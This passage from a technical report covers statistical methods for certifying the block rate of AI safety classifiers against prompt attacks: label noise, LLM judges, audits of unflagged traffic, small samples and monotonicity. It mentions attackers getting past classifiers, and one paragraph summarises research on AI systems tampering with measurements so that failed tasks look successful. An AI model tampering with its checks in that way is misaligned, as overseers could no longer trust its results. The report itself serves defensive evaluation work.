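Working by family changes what the certificate covers. If attackers will use only fresh variants of the 20 known families, in the same proportions, the developer has 400 useful attacks, and the order-statistic rule is valid for attacks from those families. If attackers will also use other families of the same general kind, the developer has a sample of only 20 families. Taking one attack from each then supports a claim about an attack from a randomly chosen new family, with large and small families counting equally. That can differ a good deal from a claim about a randomly chosen attack. When Noonan weighted questions equally instead of rows, the share of the population below his cutoff fell from 89.1% to 84.1%.

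The grouping therefore has to match the intended claim. To test a wider range of requests, Tehabsim and colleagues combined the suffix attack with 850 different harmful requests. This set has 850 families when grouped by request and one when grouped by technique, so it can support a claim about new requests that use this attack but not about other attacks.

### Harmless prompts labelled as attacks

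Suppose six of the 200 prompts in the running example are harmless but were labelled as attacks by mistake. Harmless prompts usually score low, so let these be the six lowest, with scores from 0.04 to 0.24. The order-statistic rule permits four misses and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, 0.21. All four misses are harmless prompts, so the system blocks every real attack in the set. Without the six mislabelled prompts, the rule would still permit four misses among the remaining 194 attacks, and the threshold would be 0.34. The certificate at 0.21 is valid, but the system unnecessarily blocks every legitimate request that scores between 0.21 and 0.34.

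Some labelling errors make the threshold too high. For example, a labeller may mistake the question about the Equifax breach for an attack, and the classifier may also give it a high score. If 10% of the labelled attacks are harmless prompts like this and all score above the threshold, missing 5% of the labelled attacks means missing 5.6% of the real ones. The danger is greater when labellers overlook subtle attacks that the classifier also scores low, because the calibration set then lacks the attacks that should lower the threshold. Noonan notes that a developer therefore cannot tell from the overall rate of label errors which way the threshold will move.

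Attacks that end up in the legitimate data distort the false-positive rate. Suppose 10,000 supposedly legitimate requests include 20 attacks. If the classifier blocks 19 of those attacks and 10 legitimate requests, the measured false-positive rate is 0.29%, although the true rate is 0.10%. A developer might reject a good threshold because the classifier correctly blocked these hidden attacks.

Rereading the attacks can catch labelling errors. Reviewing all 200 with the scores hidden, or at least mixing the low-scoring prompts with others, is safer than checking only the lowest-scoring ones. Those attacks determine the threshold, and a reviewer who knows that removing one will reduce false positives has a reason to call a strange attack harmless.

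### The label-noise-adjusted umbrella algorithm

When a collection is too large to reread, a developer can correct for labelling errors statistically. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) extends the order-statistic rule used here, the umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues, to mislabelled data.

They assume that the labelled attacks are a mixture in which a share *a* are real attacks and the rest are typical legitimate requests. The prompts labelled legitimate are a similar mixture, in which a share *l* are really attacks. At any threshold, the missed-attack rate among labelled attacks then exceeds the true rate by

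(1 − *a*)/(*a* − *l*) × (measured block rate − measured false-positive rate).

The developer can get every quantity in the second bracket from the wrongly labelled data and therefore needs no clean labels, only *a* and *l*. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm subtracts the correction from the upper confidence bound on the measured missed-attack rate. It then chooses the highest threshold at which the result is at most α.

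In the running example, *a* is 97%. If *l* is zero and the measured false-positive rate is 5%, nine misses give an upper bound of 7.7% and a correction of 0.03/0.97 × (95.5% − 5%), or 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting the correction from the bound leaves 4.9%. The developer could therefore allow nine misses instead of four and raise the threshold from 0.21 to 0.33, close to the 0.34 that correct labels would give. This sketch uses the same 200 prompts for the bound and the correction. The published algorithm splits the labelled attacks into three parts, one for the bound, one for the correction and one for training, and its guarantee includes error terms that shrink to zero only as the samples grow.

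Yao and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which 5% of the examples under each label were mislabelled, with α and δ both set to 5%. With 2,000 labelled examples per class, the unadjusted rule never exceeded the error limit in 1,000 runs, but its average false-positive rate was 49.1%. The adjusted rule exceeded the limit in 5.3% of runs, about as often as intended, and cut the false-positive rate to 35.0%. Both rates are high because the simulated classes overlap heavily. With 200 examples per class, the adjustment lowered the false-positive rate only from 70.6% to 68.5%. In a second test, on 4,601 emails with some labels altered and a random forest as the classifier, the adjustment reduced the less serious error from 15.2% to 12.0% and still met the limit on the more serious one.

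The method is safe only if the developer underestimates the noise. In another simulation, 5% of the examples under each label were wrong, but the algorithm corrected for 7%. The permitted failure rate was 10%, but the threshold failed in 13.6% of runs with 200 examples per class and 46.2% with 2,000. More data raised the failure rate because the sampling margin shrank while the excess correction remained. When the algorithm corrected for 3%, the threshold failed in 0.5% of runs with 2,000 examples per class, and the false-positive rate was still lower than with no correction. Even an unbiased estimate of the noise is not good enough, because it will be too high about half the time. Yao and colleagues rely on experts to supply an estimate that is safely low.

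The assumption that mislabelled prompts are typical of their true class is also doubtful for attacks, because people mislabel borderline cases most often. With 200 attacks, rereading them all is better than modelling the labelling errors.

### Language models as labellers

A language model can label far more prompts than people can, but its errors are often large and hard to see. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four versions of its instructions, and it caught between 11% and 93% of prompt injections depending on the wording. This is a small model, and a stronger one would presumably miss fewer, but a developer cannot assume that a judge is accurate just because its instructions look sensible.

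A judge does the most damage when it misses the same attacks as the classifier, which seems especially likely if both are built on the same model. Suppose the classifier blocks 360 of 400 attacks, or 90%. The judge correctly labels 342 of the blocked attacks as attacks, but only eight of the 40 missed ones. The calibration set then contains 350 attacks, of which the classifier misses eight, or 2.3%. The order-statistic rule permits at least ten misses in a set of that size, so the developer would certify a 95% block rate for a classifier that blocks 90%.

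To find attacks that the judge missed, people have to read a random sample of the prompts it called harmless, as well as a sample of those it called attacks. Nearly all the prompts it called attacks are attacks, so checking only those would not reveal the problem. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same problem with a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Its "remote" labels were almost always right, but in some groups up to 26% of the advertisements it had not labelled as remote were in fact remote.

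Asking the same judge several times adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated verdicts, so five verdicts with a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. Using different judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and only to that extent. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) studies a related case, in which a model must pass every test before release. In one configuration, making 99% of the released models acceptable took eight tests if the tests' errors were independent and 74 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3.

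### Reviewing only what the classifier flags

Many developers collect labelled attacks from live traffic by reviewing the requests that the classifier flagged. Every attack found this way scored at or above the threshold in use, so the measured block rate at that threshold is 100% whatever the true rate is. If a few missed attacks are found in other ways, the measured rate will still be close to 100%.

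Calibrating on these flagged attacks can only keep the threshold where it is or raise it, because their fifth-lowest score is at or above the old threshold. If the developer repeats the process each month, the threshold can keep rising while the block rate measured before each change stays at 100%. No calculation on the flagged attacks alone can correct this. Noonan gives an example of two populations whose scores are identical after an unknown selection, although the shares of the two populations below the same cutoff differ by 8.1 percentage points.

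The developer has to look at unflagged traffic. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that, for the same task on social media platforms, a random sample of flagged content is enough to measure how often flags are right, but measuring missed violations takes a large random sample of the content left up, because violations there are rare.

Suppose reviewers confirm 950 attacks among a month's flagged requests, and another million requests were not flagged. The developer picks 10,000 of the unflagged requests (1%) at random and has people read them all. Each attack they find stands for 100 unflagged attacks, because each unflagged attack had a one-in-100 chance of being picked.

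| Attacks found in the audit | Estimated missed attacks | Estimated block rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 90% | 63% to 99.7% |
| 2 | 200 | 83% | 57% to 98% |
| 5 | 500 | 66% | 45% to 85% |

After reading 10,000 requests and finding one attack, the developer knows only that the block rate is probably between 63% and 99.7%. The 950 confirmed attacks don't narrow this range, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having found only one attack in the 10,000 requests.

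If the classifier catches 950 attacks, it can miss at most 50 and still have a block rate of 95%. To show this at 95% confidence, the developer would have to read about 60,000 unflagged requests and find no attacks. Even a classifier that blocks 97.5% of attacks, and so misses about 24, would have only a 23% chance of passing this test. A language-model judge could screen the 60,000 requests cheaply, but any attack it overlooked would be counted as harmless, so the developer could overestimate the block rate.

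### Auditing some requests more heavily than others

Reviewers will find more missed attacks if they concentrate on requests that score just below the threshold. The developer then weights each attack they find by one divided by its probability of being selected for review. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for sorting content by quality that estimates its miss rate this way. The system records every item's audit probability so that it can calculate the weights, then divides the total weight of the violations that passed automatically by the total weight of all observed violations.

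For example, the developer could spend half of the 10,000 readings on the 20,000 requests nearest the threshold and the other half on the remaining 980,000. Each attack found near the threshold would then count as four, and each one found among the rest would count as 196. This measures the misses near the threshold well but gives a looser upper limit on total misses. If reviewers find no attacks among the lower-scoring requests, up to about 590 could still be there, compared with about 300 in all the unflagged traffic if a uniform 1% audit finds none.

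*PinSieve* also caps extreme weights, a common way to stop a single item from dominating an estimate. Here, capping is unsafe because it makes the estimated block rate too high: the attacks with the largest weights are the ones the classifier missed. With a cap of 50, a low-scoring attack that should count as 196 missed attacks would count as only 50.

Missed attacks found later can also disprove a block rate, even without an audit. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that each confirmed miss lowers the highest block rate a platform could have, even if most misses are never found. If nearly all removals are correct, a 95% target has failed once confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals, or here, more than 50 missed attacks against the 950 blocked. The check cannot show that the target was met, and it probably finds fewer misses with AI systems than on social media, because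 someone who gets past the classifier has no reason to report it.

The developer can add the attacks the audit finds to the calibration set with their weights, but the order-statistic rule no longer applies to weighted data. The audit also usually finds too few attacks to choose a threshold. If the evenly sampled 1% audit finds one attack, that attack represents 100 of an estimated 1,050 attacks, or 9.5%. To get the estimated missed-attack rate below 5%, the developer would have to lower the threshold to that single prompt's score, whatever that score is.

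## What can be done with too few labelled attacks?

Suppose the developer has only 20 labelled attacks instead of 200. A threshold at the lowest of the 20 scores misses none of them. But if a threshold missed 13.9% of all attacks, a sample of 20 would still contain no misses 5% of the time (0.861^20 = 0.05). At 95% confidence, the developer can therefore certify a block rate of only about 86%. A lower threshold would probably block more, but without further assumptions the developer can't tell from the 20 scores how much more. Certifying a 95% block rate at the same confidence takes 59 attacks, so the developer has to find another 39 or make an assumption in their place.

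Some of the 39 may be in the training set. A developer who splits 60 labelled attacks equally between training and calibration has 30 for calibration, which is too few, but one who trains the classifier on synthetic attacks can calibrate on all 60. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, choose the split by cross-validation, trying training shares from 10% to 90% and keeping the share that gives the fewest errors on the less important class. In their simulations, calibration needed a larger share when the important class was small. Choosing a new split for every data set would break the guarantee, so the developer should fix the split beforehand.

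### A weaker guarantee, or none

A developer who can't find more labelled attacks can make a weaker claim about the block rate. If the threshold is set at the lowest score among 20 labelled attacks, the higher the block rate the developer claims, the less confident they can be that the classifier achieves it.

| Confidence | Block rate that 20 attacks can certify |
|---|---|
| 99% | 79% |
| 95% | 86% |
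| 90% | 89% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 64% | 95% |

With 20 labelled attacks, conformal risk control can also still keep the average missed-attack rate below 5%. The rate averages 1/21, or about 4.8%, over calibration sets, but exceeds 5% in 36% of them.

These claims require only that attacks be independent or exchangeable, but they may be too weak to use. At a block rate of 86%, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding with a single attempt, so the system would already miss a goal of keeping that chance to 10%.

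The developer can also set the threshold on legitimate traffic alone and report how many of the 20 attacks it blocks, without certifying anything. Rahman and colleagues did something similar when they described credentials as empirically controlled, not certified. This is better than a certificate based on an unchecked assumption, as long as readers don't take "blocked 20 out of 20" to mean a block rate near 100%.

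### Assuming a shape for the score distribution

If attack scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the developer can use the mean and spread of all 20 scores to estimate the score below which 5% of attacks fall. Scores limited to the range 0 to 1 can't be exactly normal, so the assumption is more plausible for the raw score that many classifiers compute before converting it to a probability.

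If the mean μ and standard deviation σ were known, the threshold would be μ − 1.645σ, because 5% of a normal distribution lies below that point. Substituting the sample mean *x̄* and sample standard deviation *s* is another plug-in rule, and with 20 attacks it misses the target about 53% of the time. The developer needs a larger factor *k*, chosen so that *x̄* − *ks* is at or below μ − 1.645σ in 95% of samples. The rule fails when (*x̄* − μ + 1.645σ)/*s* exceeds *k*. With 20 attacks, this ratio multiplied by √20 follows a noncentral *t* distribution that doesn't depend on μ or σ. The resulting *k* is 2.396, compared with 1.84 for 200 attacks.

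Suppose the 20 raw scores have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The plug-in threshold is 3.0 − 1.645 × 1.2 = 1.03, and the corrected one is 3.0 − 2.396 × 1.2 = 0.12. The lowest of 20 normal scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, or 0.76 here. The corrected threshold is therefore probably below the scores of all the attacks the developer has collected, and any estimate of how many attacks score below it depends on the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

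Collecting more attacks doesn't correct the error from wrongly assuming that scores are normally distributed. Suppose scores instead tail off exponentially below some maximum. As the sample grows, *k* falls towards 1.645, and the threshold settles at a point that misses 7.1% of attacks instead of the intended 5%. A rare family of attacks can cause a larger error. If 8% of attacks belong to a family that scores far below the rest, a sample of 20 has a 19% chance of containing none of them. The 20 scores may then look normally distributed, and the developer will certify a 95% block rate for a threshold that lets the whole family through.

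Tong, Xia and colleagues developed a parametric threshold for samples too small for the order-statistic rule. One of their motivating examples is a lung cancer data set with 31 patients of the rarer type. They assume that the classifier's input features are normal in both classes, with the same covariances, so any weighted sum of the features is also normal. They then combine upper bounds on the mean and variance of the protected class's scores. In the results below, "failure" means that the protected error exceeded its limit, which they permitted in 10% of runs. The other error corresponds to false positives here.

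| Test | Failures, order-statistic | Failures, parametric | Other error, order-statistic | Other error, parametric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 1,000 features | 6.8% | 0.1% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| Simulation, 2,000 features | 7.3% | 0% | 24.6% | 82.4% |
| Simulation, 3,000 features | 7.9% | 0% | 33.2% | 74.8% |
| Breast cancer, 10% limit | 11.1% | 1.5% | 44.8% | 51.5% |
| Breast cancer, 5% limit | no threshold | 2.1% | no threshold | 66.3% |

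At a 5% limit, the breast cancer data had too few patients for the order-statistic rule to give a threshold, but the parametric rule gave one. Wherever both rules gave a threshold, the parametric rule was more cautious than necessary, sometimes to the point of being useless. Most of that caution comes from the bound on the variance, which becomes loose when the score depends on many features. Tong, Xia and colleagues recommend the order-statistic rule when the sample is large enough and the score depends on more than a few features.

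The factor of 2.396 avoids the loose variance bound because it needs only the 20 scores and is exact if they are normally distributed. But we can't tell from the simulations whether real attack scores are close enough to normal, because the simulated data were generated to be normal. The breast cancer data are real, but each test set had only about 25 patients from the protected class, so the failure rates are rough estimates.

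### Fitting only the tail

The threshold depends on the lowest scores, so a developer can assume a shape for those and leave the rest of the distribution alone. Extreme-value statistics provides a standard choice, the generalised Pareto distribution, which approximates the far tail of most smooth distributions. The developer picks a cutoff that a share ζ of the attacks score below, and models the share that score more than *y* below it as

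ζ(1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the tail's scale and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite score. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and if ξ is positive, very low scores are more common than in an exponential tail. To miss a share α of attacks, the threshold must lie (β/ξ)((ζ/α)^ξ − 1) below the cutoff.

This method does little for someone with 20 attacks. The lowest quarter contains five scores, and the standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of scores used, or about 0.45 for an exponential tail. The method better suits a developer who has 200 attacks but wants a 99.9% block rate, which takes 2,995 attacks to certify. If the cutoff is at the lowest 10%, 20 scores lie below it, and the standard error of ξ is still about 0.22. The following table shows the effect of misestimating ξ by one or two standard errors, with β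 = 1 and a target miss rate of 0.1%.

| Estimated ξ | Distance of threshold below cutoff | Actual miss rate if ξ is −0.2 | If ξ is 0 | If ξ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 0.10% | 0.49% | 0.95% |
| 0 | 4.6 | almost 0% | 0.10% | 0.38% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 0% | 0.005% | 0.10% |

A developer who estimates −0.2 when the true value is 0.2 will miss nearly ten times as many attacks as intended. The opposite mistake is safe but makes the classifier block far more legitimate requests.

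Extrapolation can go wrong even with very large samples. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) fitted this distribution to scores from fault-free matrix multiplications to choose a threshold for a hardware-fault detector. The goal was at most one false alarm per million multiplications. Each multiplication produces 4,096 scores, so a single score could exceed the threshold only about once in four billion. Khosla had 80 million scores, about one-fiftieth of the number needed to expect even one that high.

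Before looking at the tail, Khosla required fits from three cutoffs to give thresholds within a factor of two of each other. Two of the thresholds agreed within 6.3%. Khosla could not evaluate the third because the software had saved only the 64 highest scores from each multiplication. The two fits agreed less well on the shape of the tail, and the maximum possible scores they implied differed by 23%.

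An earlier pilot gives a stronger reason to doubt that the false-alarm rate is one in a million. One of its 2,000 fault-free multiplications scored above the final threshold, which should happen in only 0.2% of such pilots at that rate. This score is better read as evidence that the threshold is too low. Khosla instead notes that the threshold lies between this score and the highest score from another earlier sample, and takes this as a sign that neither sample determined the threshold.

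Tail fitting also assumes that the density of attack scores keeps falling smoothly below the lowest scores observed. If a separate family of attacks scores lower still, that assumption fails, as does the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

### Finding the attacks in unlabelled scores

A developer with few labels may still have millions of unlabelled scores. If the scores of attacks and of legitimate requests each follow a bell curve, the scores of all traffic follow a mixture of the two. The developer can fit both curves and their relative sizes without knowing which requests are attacks, then set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the mean of the attack curve to block 95% of attacks.

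Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tried this on a related problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Measurement tampering means that an AI system manipulates the checks on its work so that a failed task looks successful. In one of their data sets, short programs either protect a diamond in a vault or lose it, and some that lose it also fool the sensors. Two detectors scored the programs whose sensors all reported a diamond. The researchers fitted two bell curves to each detector's unlabelled scores and set a threshold meant to miss 5% of the programs that had lost the diamond. The two thresholds missed 3.8% and 3.5%.

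Both results are close to the target and on the safe side, but they come from two thresholds on one artificial data set, and the method gives no confidence level. Roger and colleagues warn that real scores may form several clusters within each class, which two curves would not fit. Fakes were also common in their data, making up at least a fifth of the programs that looked successful.

Attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic. Suppose that legitimate scores are normal with mean 0 and attack scores are normal with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that one request in 2,000 is an attack. The correct threshold is 1.36, and only about one in 3,000 requests with scores near it is an attack. If the fitted curve for legitimate requests is off by 1% there, the error is about 30 times the number of attacks, so we can't use the fit to locate the lower end of the attack curve. Attacks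 would be more common if we kept only the traffic flagged by another filter, but the resulting block rate would apply only to attacks that the filter catches.

### Generating synthetic attacks

A language model can write 10,000 attacks in an afternoon, which would end the shortage if their scores had the same distribution as those of real attacks. The distributions may differ, perhaps because the classifier was trained on output from the same generator. A threshold that blocks 98% of synthetic attacks might then block only 92% of real ones.

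| Synthetic attacks | Misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | True miss rate for real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 4.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.2% | 8% |

Adding more synthetic attacks reduces sampling error but not the difference between synthetic and real attacks, so the bound gets tighter around the wrong number. The 20 real attacks are a weak check on that difference. If the true miss rate were 8%, they would contain at most one miss about half the time, and the developer would also expect at most one miss if the rate were 2%.

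*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) argues that a valid method has to assume or learn how synthetic and real data are related. Its method learns this from earlier tasks that have both kinds of data, and widens the interval for a new task according to the errors synthetic data produced on the old ones. A developer could use attack categories that already have plenty of real examples as the earlier tasks. By the ranking argument behind conformal risk control, 95% confidence would require at least 19 of these categories. The method assumes that the new category is exchangeable with the old ones, which is doubtful when real attacks are scarce because the category is new or unusually hard to attack.

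*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) combines a small real calibration set with a large synthetic one and aims for guarantees that hold for any real and synthetic distributions. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the approach to other problems, including hypothesis tests. Such methods can make better use of real data when the synthetic data are good. But a guarantee that holds for any synthetic attacks must hold even when they are worthless, so 20 real attacks still aren't enough for a 95% certificate.

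### A few human labels and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human labels to correct a large number of machine labels. Suppose that red-teamers have made thousands of attempts, and the developer wants to know what share both got past the classifier and obtained real help. A language-model judge labels *n* of the attempts, while people and the judge both label another *m* chosen at random. The estimate is

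θ̂ = *p̂* − (1/*m*) Σ (*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ),

where *p̂* is the share of the *n* attempts that the judge counts as missed attacks, and *Ŷ*ⱼ and *Y*ⱼ are the judge's label and the human label for attempt *j*, each either 1 or 0. The sum measures how much the judge overcounts. (This gives missed attacks as a share of attempts. To get a block rate, the developer also has to estimate how many attempts were real attacks.)

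*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is. Its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* plus the variance of the judge's error divided by *m*, where *p* is the judge's long-run value of *p̂*. More machine labels shrink only the first term. If 5% of attempts are missed attacks and the judge labels 10,000, the formula gives these standard deviations, in percentage points:

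| Labels used | With 20 human labels | With 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Plus a judge that finds 80% of missed attacks and wrongly adds 2% of other attempts | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Plus a judge that finds 50% and wrongly adds 5% | 6.0 | 1.9 |

With 200 human labels, adding the better judge helps about as much as adding 116 more human labels, while adding the worse judge does harm. As a rule of thumb, a judge helps only if its error rate is lower than the rate of missed attacks, so a stricter target requires a more accurate judge.

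*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) extends the same idea from estimation to choosing a threshold with a stated failure probability, δ. For losses of 0 or 1, the method adds together two exact binomial upper bounds. The first is on the rate of misses according to the machine labels, and the second is on how often the machine labels overlook a miss, calculated from the human-labelled sample alone. The method divides δ between the two bounds, with most going to the second.

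With 20 human labels, the second bound alone is 14%, even if the judge made no mistakes on them. The developer then cannot certify a 5% limit with any number of machine labels, and the minimum is again about 60 human labels. Above that minimum, machine labels help. With 200 human labels, 10,000 machine labels and no overlooked misses, the second bound is 1.5% if the developer assigns it 4.5 of the 5 percentage points of δ. The developer can then accept an observed miss rate of about 3.0% in the machine-labelled data, compared with 2% (four in 200) under the ordinary rule.

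Einbinder and colleagues tested their methods on photographs, using an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels. The set had to contain the right label at least 85% of the time, and a method was allowed to miss this target with a probability of at most 10%. The machine labels came from a model that was right about 81% of the time. Pooling them with the human labels failed because the same model had produced both the labels and the scores, so the sets were more likely to contain its labels than the true ones. A version using a normal approximation missed the target in 18% of the random splits with 130 human labels. The exact version for 0-or-1 losses met its guarantee and was less cautious than using human labels alone when there were few of them. With a few thousand human labels, a more general bound was tighter.

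The better judge in the table is wrong on only 2.9% of attempts, so more than half of the time, a sample of 20 human-labelled attempts would contain none of its errors, and the normal approximation would treat the judge as perfect.

Machine labels can also fail to help. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language-model judges with workers' ratings of AI responses to occupational tasks. The median change in the estimate's standard deviation from adding the judges' predictions was zero across the settings tested. The intervals were wider with the predictions than without them for every number of human labels. Even after recalibration, the best judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Recalibration removed nearly all of the judges' average bias, but so did replacing their scores with a constant, so a small average error is not evidence that a judge can tell one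 case from another.

All of these methods also require the human-labelled and machine-labelled inputs to come from the same distribution. Twenty attacks from a bounty programme can't correct a judge's labels on live traffic, where both the attacks and the judge's mistakes may differ. The human labels have to come from a random audit of that traffic.

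## Where does the method assume monotonicity, and what happens when it fails?

A quantity is monotone in the threshold if it only moves one way as the threshold falls. For a safety classifier, monotonicity can mean three things: lowering the threshold only adds to the inputs the system blocks, a higher score means an attack is more likely, or lowering the threshold reduces the number of attacks that succeed. The guarantee on the block rate requires only the first.

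### Lowering the threshold only adds blocked inputs

If a single fixed classifier scores every input and a developer lowers the threshold from 0.34 to 0.21, the system still blocks everything it blocked before, plus the inputs that score between the two values. The missed-attack rate therefore can't rise, however bad the classifier is.

Monotonicity is why a developer can try every threshold without correcting for the number tried. Normally, the more options you try, the more likely it is that one looks better than it is by luck. If 20 unrelated classifiers each miss 5% of attacks overall, and each is tested on its own sample of 200 attacks, each has a 2.6% chance of missing four or fewer, and the chance that at least one does so is 41%.

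Bates and colleagues avoid this problem by raising a single threshold only while the confidence bound stays below 5%. Let *q* be the threshold with a true missed-attack rate of exactly 5%. Every threshold that misses too many attacks lies above *q*, so the procedure can go wrong only by passing *q*. It passes *q* only if the bound there is below 5%, the true rate, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other thresholds the developer tries. Without monotonicity, there would be no single threshold that the procedure has to pass before it can go wrong, and Bates and colleagues note that the developer would need a bound that holds at all settings at once.

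The argument fails if anything besides the threshold changes. A developer who lowers the threshold and also installs a new version of the classifier may let through attacks that the old version blocked.

The developer also has to fix the target before looking at the scores. They might prefer to see the whole trade-off first, and then accept a 93% block rate because false positives drop sharply there. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) allows this by using bounds that hold at every threshold simultaneously, including whichever one the developer picks. With few attacks, these bounds are loose. The best-known one, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, adds as much to the sample miss rate as Hoeffding's inequality does, so with 200 attacks the developer could not certify a 5% miss rate even with no misses.

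### A higher score means a likelier attack

The guarantee holds even for random scores, but keeping false positives low requires higher scores to be more suspicious than lower ones. To block a given share of attacks with the fewest false positives, a system should block the inputs whose scores are most common among attacks relative to legitimate requests. A threshold does this only if that ratio rises with the score.

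A classifier that reacts mainly to alarming words might give high scores to students and journalists who name pathogens openly, and only moderate scores to attackers who disguise their requests.

| Score | Share of attacks | Share of legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 3% | 8% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 96% | 4% |
| Below 0.5 | 1% | 88% |

A threshold of 0.5 blocks 99% of attacks and 12% of legitimate requests. Blocking only requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8 would stop 96% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. Both rules meet a 95% target, but the threshold blocks three times as many legitimate requests. Raising it slightly would barely help, because any threshold that meets the target also blocks the 8% of legitimate requests that score above 0.8.

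The developer can convert the score into a new one that ranks inputs by the ratio and apply the order-statistic rule to the new score. The conversion must not use the calibration data. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, similarly proves that the guarantee still holds when several scores are combined into one, if the combination is fixed independently of the calibration sample. In Kotte's experiments on language models, combined scores ranked outputs only slightly better than single scores and did not increase the number of cases that could be certified.

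Estimating the ratio also takes labelled attacks, which are scarce. And if the system lets the highest scores through, attackers can easily evade it by making a request look more alarming. Retraining the classifier on alarming but legitimate requests would probably be safer.

### Lowering the threshold reduces successful attacks

A lower threshold blocks at least as many of the attacks in any fixed collection, but attackers may change their behaviour when they are blocked. Suppose a lower threshold cuts the missed-attack rate from 5% to 3%, but attackers now make four independent attempts each instead of two, perhaps because an instant block takes less of their time than a long, useless reply. Each attacker's chance of succeeding at least once then rises from 9.8% to 11.5%.

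Ordinary users can cause the same problem. Suppose 1,000 attackers each try once, and 50 succeed at the old threshold and 30 should succeed at the new one. The new threshold also blocks more legitimate users, who may find a phrasing that gets past the classifier and share it. If 50 of the attackers learn that phrasing and it always works, about 79 of the 1,000 succeed.

The calibration data can't show these effects, because the scores come from attacks people wrote before the threshold changed. The developer has to run the system both ways and compare outcomes. In Ray's tests of an AI agent with and without a guard, the weaker guard reduced the number of successful attacks by seven overall, far fewer than its blocks alone would suggest.

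### The share of attacks among allowed inputs

Some quantities, such as the share of attacks among allowed inputs, can rise as the threshold falls even if nobody changes their behaviour. A customer might care about this share more than the block rate. The example at the start of the report, with invented scores for ten attacks and ten legitimate requests, shows how this happens.

| Threshold | Attacks allowed | Legitimate requests allowed | Share of attacks among allowed inputs |
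|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.25 blocks three more legitimate requests and no more attacks, so the one remaining attack makes up a larger share of what gets through. A developer who limits that share to 15% could use 0.45 or 0.20, but not 0.25.

This share also depends on how common attacks are, so the developer can't estimate it from 200 collected attacks. The developer needs a random sample of traffic with every allowed request labelled. To show with 95% confidence that at most one allowed request in 10,000 is an attack, people would have to label about 30,000 allowed requests and find no attacks among them.

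Statisticians know the same problem as selective classification, in which a model answers only when it is confident and the error rate counts only its answers. According to Kotte, if a share μ of all answers would be wrong and at most a share α of the answers given may be wrong, any method must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all answers. By the same formula, if 20% of the inputs reaching a classifier are attacks and at most 5% of the allowed inputs may be attacks, even a perfect classifier must block at least 15.8% of inputs.

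### Systems with two thresholds

Many systems have one threshold for the prompt and another for the model's reply, and block the exchange if either score reaches its threshold. Lowering one threshold while keeping the other fixed can only add blocked exchanges. But pairs of thresholds can't all be ranked from least to most strict. For example, a system with a prompt threshold of 0.3 and a reply threshold of 0.6 blocks an attack whose prompt scores 0.4 and whose reply scores 0.2, but misses one whose prompt scores 0.2 and whose reply scores 0.5. With a prompt threshold of 0.5 and a reply threshold of 0.4, it misses the first attack and blocks the second.

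The pairs that miss exactly 5% of attacks therefore form a curve rather than a point, and a search over all pairs could cross that curve by mistake in many places. The simplest solution is to choose a path in advance on which neither threshold rises, such as lowering both together in steps of 0.01. The sweep argument works along that path, but it may not include the pair with the fewest false positives.

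### Making the loss monotone

If a loss isn't monotone, the developer can replace it with its running maximum, which is the highest value the loss takes at the current setting or any more cautious one. This new loss can't rise as the setting becomes more cautious, and it is never below the original, so any upper bound on it also holds for the original.

Replacing the loss with its running maximum can make the result useless, for example when the developer wants to limit the share of attacks among allowed inputs. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes the equivalent error for selective classification as an average loss. Here, the loss would be 1 for an allowed attack, 0 for an allowed legitimate request and α for any blocked input. The average loss is at most α exactly when attacks make up at most a share α of the allowed inputs. A legitimate request's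 loss rises from 0 to α when the system starts to block it. Some threshold is low enough to block it, so the running maximum of its loss is always α. An allowed attack still has a loss of 1, so the average of the new loss is at most α only if no attacks get through, and the developer would have to block nearly everything.

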